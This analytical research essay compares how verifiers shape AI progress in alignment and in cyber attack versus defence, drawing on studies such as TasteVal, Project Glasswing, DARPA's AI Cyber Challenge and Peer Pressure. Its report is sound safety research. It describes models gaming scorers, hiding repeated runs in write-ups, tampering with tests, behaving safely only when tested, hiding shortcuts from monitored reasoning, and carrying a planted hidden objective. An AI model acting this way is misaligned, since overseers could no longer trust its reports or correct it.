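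METR could make such an estimate because scores on many capability tests can be combined into one index. Alignment is harder to sum up in one number. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between tests. A model that does well on one test is therefore only slightly more likely to do well on another, so it would be hard to tell whether alignment research had also doubled in speed.

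The main reply is that much alignment work is ordinary engineering with measurable results. Public tests already check whether models deceive, flatter users or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Capability research also involves judgments that no program can score, such as which problems to study and what a surprising result means. On this view, AI will speed up the checkable parts of both fields first.

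### How well AI does research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. Its eight tasks came from AI development and included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, using up to 40 hours on a single AI processor. A program scored the results. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

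Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has grown more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months.

The program could measure which solution worked better, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn had also deliberately chosen tasks that were easy to check. To see how much this helped the models, they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to guess what the final test would measure and build their own checks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

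With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts could see the scores as they worked. If the effect is real, losing the verifier halves a model's efficiency, which would delay alignment research by only about three months at the recent rate of progress. However, these tasks still had a definite goal and a hidden score, and many alignment questions have neither.

A visible score doesn't guarantee good research either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

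Both models repeated nearly identical runs, so random variation made their methods look better, and they hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. The program could score each trained model, but people had to work out whether a gain came from luck, an older method or a new idea. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher but still didn't match it. Capability research is therefore harder to check automatically than assumed in the argument.

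Human experts scored the agents' work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

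The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised hand-picked data and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. They may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers in mind, and two papers are a small sample.

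The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for comments, but it never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive rapid progress through RL. But the agents gave this reviewer no good papers, so its rejections don't show whether it could recognise one. A verifier that rejects everything never passes bad work, but its signal (1 − a − b) is zero.

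None of these studies directly compares safety research with capability research. The nearest evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. Models may therefore be worse at judging safety proposals than at running checkable experiments. But the results are hard to compare because *TASTE* scores models against human opinion, while *TasteVal* scores them against results. A fair comparison would give the same agents safety and capability problems of similar difficulty, with and without a visible score.

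### Alignment problems with a score

People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's error-prone labels. The researchers had the true labels, so they could score any method exactly:

Gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy if trained on true labels − weak model's accuracy)

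Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with true labels, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The agents' best method also worked on maths and programming data. Another of their top methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring that none of the researchers had predicted, for example by keeping whichever run got lucky. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of alignment research will shift from having ideas to designing good tests. This partly supports the original argument, since somebody still has to build the verifier.

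Chen and colleagues gave similar agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception and flattery. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five tests without seeing the test questions. A further test, which the agents didn't know about, checked whether the improvement was general. For every fault, the model treated with the top method beat the untreated model on this further test.

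For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

The check for side effects was also too weak to reliably catch drops in instruction-following smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten treated models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A developer who relied on the check could make a model safer but noticeably less useful without realising.

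In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated conduct audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. AI agents can therefore already do useful alignment work on large models when a test exists. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't do the same for new or rare faults, because there is no score to improve.

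### Rewarding good conduct

RL can also improve a model's behaviour without an exact verifier. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and wrote criteria for a good reply to each. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier exists. A good reply withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

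The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically clear on 30 tests, and the new model was clearly worse on three. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in programming. OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with its own tests, but the results suggest that developers can train good conduct with written criteria and a small share of the training data.

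Ordinary RLVR may also preserve safe behaviour. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used five sets of harmful requests to test Qwen models trained on maths or programming. They found that this training could improve reasoning without making the models more willing to give harmful answers.

Their theory explains when to expect this. Let g be the chance that a particular way of doing a task earns the reward, and s the chance that it is safe. Training multiplies the probability of each approach by w = e^(g/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The change in average safety is

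Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), is positive if safe approaches tend to earn more reward and negative if they tend to earn less. E[w] is the average of w. If safety and reward are unrelated, as they may be in simple maths, training doesn't change safety.

Suppose a model attempts a programming task honestly half of the time and passes in 40% of those attempts. In the other half, it tampers with the tests and always passes. With β at 0.5, training would cut the share of honest attempts from 50% to 23%. The share would stay at 50% if both approaches passed equally often. RLVR therefore preserves good conduct only if cheating doesn't earn more reward.

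*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four training environments with different loopholes that models could exploit to earn more reward. The researchers did not tell the models to exploit the loopholes, but the models often learned to do so, for example by overstating their confidence in their answers or by behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Their ordinary task scores sometimes stayed the same or rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. The bad habits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but in several cases they lasted longer when a model had learned them through RL than when it had copied them from another model.

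A reward meant to improve safety can hide a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

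### Planting faults to test auditors

Auditors don't know in advance which faults a model has, so they can't tell how many they have missed. Researchers can solve this by training a known fault into a model and asking auditors who haven't been told about it to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not.

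Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score an AI auditor in the same way and use the score as a reward in RL. They also need to include healthy models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting a hidden aim in every model. If an auditor found 75% of planted faults and wrongly reported faults in 10% of healthy models, its signal would be 0.65, close to the signal from CyberGym's check on attacks.

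A high score wouldn't prove the auditor could find natural faults, which may be subtler or of a kind nobody has thought to plant. Researchers could make the test more realistic by training models in environments with known loopholes, like those in the ICML study. The models would then develop faults through ordinary RL, and the researchers would still know where to look.

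## Transfer from attack to defence, and other causes of a gap

Better verifiers for attack tasks would favour attackers only if most of what a model learned from those tasks did not help it with defence. Bug finding clearly transfers, because both attackers and defenders need it. The evidence that other skills transfer is mixed and mostly indirect. If there is a gap between attack and defence, it could also have causes unrelated to verifiers, such as the time people take to install fixes.

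### How transfer changes the gap

Suppose that a year of direct training raises a model's attack score by a points and its defence score by d points, and that a share t of each gain carries over to the other skill. Attack then improves by a + td and defence by d + ta, so the gap grows by

(1 − t)(a − d)

If developers gain 20 points from attack training and 5 from defence training, the gap grows by 12 points when 20% of each gain transfers to the other skill, but by only 3 when 80% does. This is a simplification, since transfer may be stronger in one direction and points on different tests aren't equivalent. But it shows that the argument depends on low transfer as well as an imbalance in training.

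For bug finding, t should be close to 1, because attackers and maintainers search for flaws in the same way. Exploiting a flaw and repairing it are different jobs, but some of the attacker's understanding helps with the repair, because someone who knows why a malicious input works knows roughly what to change in the code.

Training on ordinary programming may matter more than either attack or defence training. Xiaomi used 17 times as many coding tasks as security tasks, so even a small carry-over from coding could outweigh the effect of the security training. Writing a repair is programming, which suggests that coding practice helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

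### What training experiments show

The direct way to measure t is to train a model on attack alone and test its defence. Normann and colleagues trained and tested their model on taking control of computers. Lbath and colleagues trained and tested theirs on repair, and CyberFactory's training examples mixed attack with defence. None of these experiments measures transfer from one side to the other.

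Lbath and colleagues provide evidence about transfer from an easier check to a harder one. Their RL training raised the model's scores on SEC-bench and on the stricter PatchBench by almost the same number of points. But the test included only 53 PatchBench flaws, so the close match may be luck.

Transfer to more distant tasks looks weaker. For example, one of DeepSeek's rounds of RL on reasoning did not improve a measure of user preference. Transfer can also fail between stages of an attack. Xiaomi's smaller model learned to trigger flaws but rarely to exploit them. If skills stay this close to the training tasks, attackers also lose much of the benefit of easy verifiers. Training on checkable attack tasks favours attackers only if it carries over better to the rest of an attack than to defence, and none of these studies compared the two.

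Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its worldview, so the claim is a considered opinion, not a measurement. It fits the study in which agents did all the engineering for two research projects but wrote papers that the experts rejected. Kapoor also worked on that study.

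The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks can grow even when some skill transfers from one to the other. If a model gains 20 points on verifiable tasks and 8 on open-ended ones, the gap grows even though the model has improved at both. Attack and defence each include both kinds of task, so the gap is not simply one between attack and defence.

### The case for teaching AI to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes using for defence the fact that it is easy to check whether an attack worked. It considers a criminal who wants to profit from many victims and is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled labour. Such a criminal can run an open model privately and remove its safeguards, so refusals, filtered training data and account checks offer little protection. The paper concludes that defenders should build the best attacking agents before criminals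 do.

The plan has three steps:

1. Train the agents with RL in isolated copies of real systems, where a program can tell whether an exploit worked.
2. Keep the agents there, and record everything they do.
3. Use the records to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and release those agents to the public.

The most serious objection is that the paper's plan depends on keeping powerful attacking agents contained, even though the paper argues that access controls fail once a model leaks or somebody else reproduces it. It also concedes that restricting such skills to responsible researchers would be even harder than creating them. It answers that attackers will develop these agents anyway. That is persuasive if holding back would delay attackers only slightly, but much less so if the defenders' own research gives attackers the agents early. The paper doesn't estimate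 how long holding back would delay attackers or how much sooner the research would give them the agents.

The plan's last step also assumes that records of attacks can improve a defensive agent. This still needs testing, since the paper reports no experiment in which they did. A record shows which input worked, so it can easily be turned into a test that a repair must pass. But defenders would need other sources to learn which change would fix the cause and whether the program would still work afterwards.

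### Other reasons why attackers might pull ahead

Attackers can fail most of the time and still profit. Suppose an agent breaks into 2% of its targets, each attempt costs $3, and a break-in earns $1,000. A thousand attempts cost $3,000 and bring in $20,000. A defender whose agent secured 98% of the same thousand servers would still leave 20 open. These invented figures illustrate how an unreliable attacker can do well against a very reliable defender. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* makes the same point about costs, and adds that cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack small or obscure systems that criminals used to ignore.

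Attackers' tolerance for failure would still give them an advantage if training improved attack and defence equally. This advantage would appear in the number of break-ins but not in tests that allow each side one attempt. If attackers were ahead even on one-attempt tests of matched tasks, their tolerance for failure could not explain the lead.

Demand and existing data also influence what developers train on. Xiaomi chose flaw reproduction because it had a huge supply of tasks and a reliable verifier, so its choice doesn't show which mattered more. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether developers train more on tasks with plenty of data but poor verifiers, or on tasks with good verifiers but little data. If developers mostly trained on the first group, the supply of data would be the better explanation. Demand could favour defence, since far more companies can legally buy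 repairs than break-ins.

Part of the gap may come from how the skills are measured. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, the best scores at the start of 2026 were 28.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger flaws, and 22.3% on SEC-bench, which tests repair. Both scores have since risen sharply, and the repair scores have caught up with the attack scores, but SEC-bench accepts patches that hide a crash without fixing the flaw.

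Benchmarks can therefore hide a defensive weakness when a test is too lenient. They can also hide defensive progress when a test is missing, which Lbath and colleagues suspect happened with patching. Experts could check this by grading samples of attack and defence work without knowing the benchmark results. If their grades showed a much smaller gap than the benchmark scores, measurement would explain much of the benchmark gap.

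Defenders also have to get each repair written, accepted and installed. An attacker needs only a working exploit.

### Project Glasswing and the queue for repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes two efforts. About 50 partner organisations searched mainly their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the detailed figures on valid reports and patches come from this scan. Anthropic's public dashboard has newer numbers, which cover flaws of every severity.

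| Stage of the open-source scan | 22 May, serious flaws only | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws suggested by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Found valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of reported flaws as of May and 12% as of November. These figures can't show a trend, because the November figures include less serious flaws, which maintainers may leave for later. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers may have had little time to act on them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms that need no patch.

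In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers also had too much work, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Reviewers were another bottleneck. By November, they had looked at only 17% of the suggested flaws, according to Anthropic.

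Companies patched their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable at hacking than Mythos. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix, and a company can check a patch with its own tests. Still, the companies were faster with a weaker model, so the model's skill probably wasn't what slowed the open-source projects.

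Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds it strange that so few of the flaws have been patched and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its account. VulnCheck, a security vendor, found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that Claude's severity ratings differed from the maintainers'. Anthropic itself reports that reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the supposedly serious flaws as both real and serious. The delay in repairing flaws is harder to dispute, because maintainers describe it too.

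### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The repair of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows how security depends on both the skill of attackers and defenders and the speed of everyone else. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the main flaw. If a request used up its allowed memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

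A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. Some proposed repairs would have broken existing software or made servers easier to crash, and others would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the repair stalled repeatedly. The Foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

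On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Twelve days later Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported it within two weeks. The Foundation then made the repair its top priority.

Attack skill helped the defenders here, because a working exploit proved that a problem they had put off was dangerous. The near-simultaneous reports also suggest that AI-assisted searchers often find the same flaws. This overlap weakens the attacker's advantage in Anderson's example, where each side finds different bugs, but it gives defenders less time to fix a flaw before somebody else finds it.

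The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and a day after details leaked. Disclosure had been planned for 22 October, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026). Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) describes many sites going offline as a precaution.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. The attacker had either obtained details of the flaw or found it independently. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The statement is compatible with this timing but hard to prove, because an earlier attacker might have gone unnoticed.

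After the patches were released, website operators still had to spend the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed correctly. Attack activity rose soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 30 October many servers were still unpatched, but there had been no wave of mass break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to the effort to get patches to the largest hosting companies before the public release, and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

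In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass break-ins, because we would expect that whether the defence had succeeded or the threat had been exaggerated.

The repair was also faulty, despite months of work by specialists. In November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from an incomplete fix for the October flaws.

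Meanwhile, AI was adding to the team's workload. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) counts 15 flaws published between July and mid-October, and 106 reports that the team closed because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a security flaw. Ruling out a false report takes about as long as confirming a real one. The team uses AI to test and sort reports, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch.

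The difficulty of checking repairs explains part of what happened. The team might have settled on a repair sooner if it could have easily tested each proposal against all the software that depends on PHP. But a better verifier would not have stopped the leak, funded more staff or helped operators find the servers that needed the update.

### An experiment to isolate verifiability

Researchers could separate the effect of verifiers from the other causes by training copies of one model on the same flaws with the same amount of computing. CyberGym-E2E's 920 tasks would be a good starting point, because each has a flawed program, an input that triggers the flaw and a set of working tests. The researchers would keep 200 flaws for the final test and train separate copies with six verifiers:

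| Task | Accurate verifier | Verifier with random errors | Cheap verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | The input triggers the intended flaw | The same, with 25% of verdicts reversed | Any crash passes |
| Repair the flaw | The patch blocks many variations of the input and the program still works | The same, with 25% of verdicts reversed | The original input no longer causes a crash |

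Reversing a quarter of the verdicts reduces the signal, 1 − a − b, from about 1 to 0.5 for both tasks. The quickly built verifiers show what happens when a developer makes little effort. Another copy of the model would train on ordinary programming for the same time, to show how much both skills improve without security training.

The model must also start with similar success rates on both tasks and solve each often enough for RL to work. The researchers could adjust these rates by describing each flaw in more or less detail.

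Every copy would then attempt both tasks on the 200 unseen flaws. The researchers would score the results with the accurate verifiers, and experts who didn't know how each copy had been trained would grade a sample. If verifier quality is the main cause of a gap, attack and repair should improve by similar amounts when their verifiers are equally accurate, and the gap should appear only with the cheap verifiers. If attack still improves faster with equally accurate verifiers, the gap has another cause, such as what the model learned before RL. The repair scores of the copies trained only on attack would also give the first direct estimate of t.

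With 200 flaws and success rates near 50%, a difference of up to about 10 points between two copies could be due to chance, so the researchers would need several runs for each verifier, perhaps 35 in all. The runs would cover only memory errors, which are among the easiest flaws to check. An equivalent experiment on intrusion detection would be harder to design because the matching attack skill, staying hidden, also lacks a reliable verifier.

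## Using attacks and planted faults to train defenders

A developer who plants a flaw or stages an attack has a known answer to score a defender against, just as researchers do when they train a fault into an AI model to test auditors. In computer security, this idea has led to four methods:

| Method | What goes in | What earns a reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Real software with a flaw added, and an input that triggers it | Finding or repairing the flaw | Natural flaws may be different |
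| Replay | Logs of known attacks and of ordinary activity | An alert for each attack and silence otherwise | A variation may get past |
| Decoys | Fake files and passwords | Catching anyone who touches them | An intruder may avoid them |
| Learning attacker | An attacking model that improves during training | Spotting or stopping its attacks | The attacker doesn't know every attack |

### Planting flaws in real software

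A developer who plants a flaw in a program also has the original, which is an example of a correct repair. Planting flaws also means that the supply of tasks no longer depends on how many natural flaws people discover and publish. CWE-bench uses planted flaws.

A planted flaw should be as hard to notice as a natural one. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant flaws in 80 open-source projects and kept only those that passed two checks. The altered program had to pass all the project's own tests, and an input had to trigger the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts (6.4%) succeeded. When agents had one try with no feedback, 68% of their altered programs passed the projects' tests, but none passed the second check.

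The team then trained Gemma models to imitate successful repairs of these flaws. The largest model's score on SEC-bench rose from 58.0% to 72.7%. On a stricter test in programming languages that weren't in the training data, its score rose only from 12.2% to 14.8%. This was supervised training, but the same checks could supply rewards for RL.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) points out two ways in which planted flaws can mislead. The added code may differ in style from the code around it, so a model could learn to spot the change in style instead of the flaw. The original program may also contain real flaws that nobody knows about, and a model that reports one gets marked wrong. Brumley's method of running every input a model submits would solve the second problem for flaws that a program can confirm.

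Artificial flaws may also behave differently from real ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that only about 4% of the candidate artificial flaws from one collection failed in exactly the same way as the real flaws. The others may still be useful for practice, but a high score on them would be weaker evidence of the ability to repair real flaws.

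### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA built its AI Cyber Challenge mainly around planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models could not have seen them in training. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources they needed for setup. This also stopped them from downloading the original programs and comparing them with the altered versions.

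A system could earn points in four ways:

- Up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw was real.
- Up to 6 points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working.
- Up to 1 point for correctly judging whether an automated flaw report was valid.
- Up to 7 points for correctly linking the evidence about one flaw, with up to 7 points deducted for a wrong link.

The points for the first three tasks fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, though only by 6% if half of its submissions were wrong. In the semifinal, teams had to trigger a flaw themselves before they could get credit for patching it. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the inputs found by any of the teams. This made shallow repairs less likely to pass and let a team do well at patching even if it was weak at finding flaws.

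The table combines results from DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and the agency's closing slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Share of found flaws that teams patched | 68% | 80% |

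Epp's lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, come from an early count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63. The two rounds used different flaws and budgets, so the table can't show exactly how much the systems improved. But teams patched a larger share of the flaws they found in the final, so the table gives no sign that patching fell behind detection.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to the slides, a task is any successful submission, including a judgement about somebody else's report. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure overstates the cost of one patch, because several teams often patched the same flaw.

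Even with a planted flaw and a known attack, the automatic checks passed many bad patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues later gave the flaws from the contest's final to two simpler AI agents. Experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The contest's two highest-scoring teams had error rates of 16% and 21%. The more accurate systems generally tried several attacks on each patch, generated more inputs to test it, or had a language model review it.

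The final ranking is a poor measure of skill. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to how reliably their systems kept running.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang, Park and colleagues list 25. By the following March, the finalists had found another 83 in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams had built their systems for planted flaws and a scoring program, so they first had to adapt them to real flaws and human readers. Systems developed on planted flaws can therefore be useful on real software, though nobody knows what share of the real flaws they missed.

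### Replaying recorded attacks

Epp recommends testing intrusion-detection rules much as programmers retest for old bugs after each change to their code. A developer replays logs from a known attack to see whether the rule raises an alert, then replays ordinary logs to see whether it raises none. Epp calls the method "massively underinvested" but gives no measurements of how well it works.

The ordinary logs matter as much as the attacks. In Epp's example of a company with a million events a day, a rule would be useful only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless events. To be 95% confident that a rule is this accurate, a developer would have to replay about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm, because a rule with exactly that error rate would pass this test only 5% of the time. The company produces that many events in just over seven hours. But real events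 often repeat, so the developer should use logs from many days and departments.

Recordings of attacks are scarcer, and a model could learn to recognise details of a recording instead of the attack itself. For example, it might write a rule that looks for the name of the attacker's computer, which would miss the same attack in another network. Developers can discourage this by scoring each rule on fresh recordings of the same attack from other networks. They also have to check the ordinary logs for unnoticed intrusions, since a rule that detected one would lose points for a false alarm.

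A recorded attack doesn't change in response to what the defender does. If the defender would have cut off the intruder at the third step, the rest of the recording shows events that would never have happened. Replaying recorded attacks is therefore a good way to test detection but a poor way to test containment.

### Decoys

Decoys, such as the fake passwords that Epp recommends, work even in a live network, where a defender has no list of the attacker's actions. A developer can use a decoy's alarm to label the events that led up to it, which gives a detector examples of a real intruder's behaviour. Backup programs and curious employees sometimes touch decoys too, so someone still has to investigate the alarms.

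An alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack than the absence of an alarm is of safety. Suppose a company hides 20 fake passwords among 1,000 real ones, and using a fake sets off an alarm. An intruder who tries 50 passwords at random has a 64% chance of using at least one fake, but one who tries only five has a 9% chance. A developer who treated every day without an alarm as free of attacks would train the detector to ignore careful intruders.

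Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking language model in a simulated network where the defender earned its score through decoys. The defender averaged 4,575 points against the simulator's usual attacker but 36 against the trained one, because the trained attacker had learned to recognise and avoid suspicious machines. Defenders who use decoys for training therefore need to change them regularly and test them on attackers that expect them.

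### Training against an attacker that learns

A scripted attacker repeats the same behaviour, so a defender can earn a high score by learning it. Masukawa and colleagues tested four other defenders in a second simulator, which gives negative scores for damage. The defenders' scores were on average 628% worse against their trained attacker than against a scripted one. The best defender's score fell from −133 against the scripted attacker to −850 against the trained one, and another's fell from −202 to −2,084.

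Training was only part of the reason, since the same language model made the scores 183% worse on average even without it. A more conventional RL attacker made them only 36% worse. The researchers also kept the defenders fixed while each attacker learned to beat one of them. The experiment therefore shows that defenders trained on scripts can be fragile, but not whether they would recover with practice against the new attacker.

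In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained both an attacking model and a defending model. The attacker edits a real application, either to insert a hidden flaw or to make a harmless change of similar size, and the defender has to tell which it was. The attacker is rewarded only if the program still works and a test confirms that the flaw is present or absent as intended, which gives the defender a reliable answer to learn from. The researchers trained four attackers and four defenders because a single pair tended to settle on one strategy and stop learning.

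The defender was then tested on four applications it hadn't seen, written in three languages absent from its training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed edits it caught and the share of harmless edits it passed, was 64.8%, compared with 59.3% after supervised training and 60.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Guessing would score 50%. The defender's lead over Opus fell from 15.8 points on the application it trained on to 4.4 points on the new ones. In a separate test on 172 published flaws in real projects, a larger defender found 23, compared with 10 after supervised training and 7 without training.

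The method also worked for chatbot safety, reducing the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for an existing filter. All of these results come from the Amazon team that designed the method.

Other experiments also suggest that both sides need variety and a fair match, since a one-sided contest would teach neither side much. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model against a diverse group of defending models, and the defenders improved on tests outside their training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gave the attacker practice in advance because the defender would otherwise dominate.

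Contests between today's models could also supply training material. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers hide flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, then had AI reviewers try to find and repair them. A program reran each attack after the review to decide the winner. Three reviewers stopped 85–91% of 1,088 working attacks. They missed more when they had to read a long project history. On the same 143 attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the relevant changes and 80% when it saw everything. Yang and colleagues propose training better reviewers on the attacks that still worked after review.

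### Saghir's five limits

Saghir agrees that a learning attacker gives defenders a useful score, but he lists five reasons why it can't prove them safe.

His main objection is that a defender learns only about attacks that the attacking model can produce. *Peer Pressure* and *GPT-Red* show that some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar software and tests, but they don't show that a defender would notice a completely new kind of attack. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, the attacking model hardly improved on a type of weakness it hadn't practised, and a defender trained against such a model would probably have the same gap.

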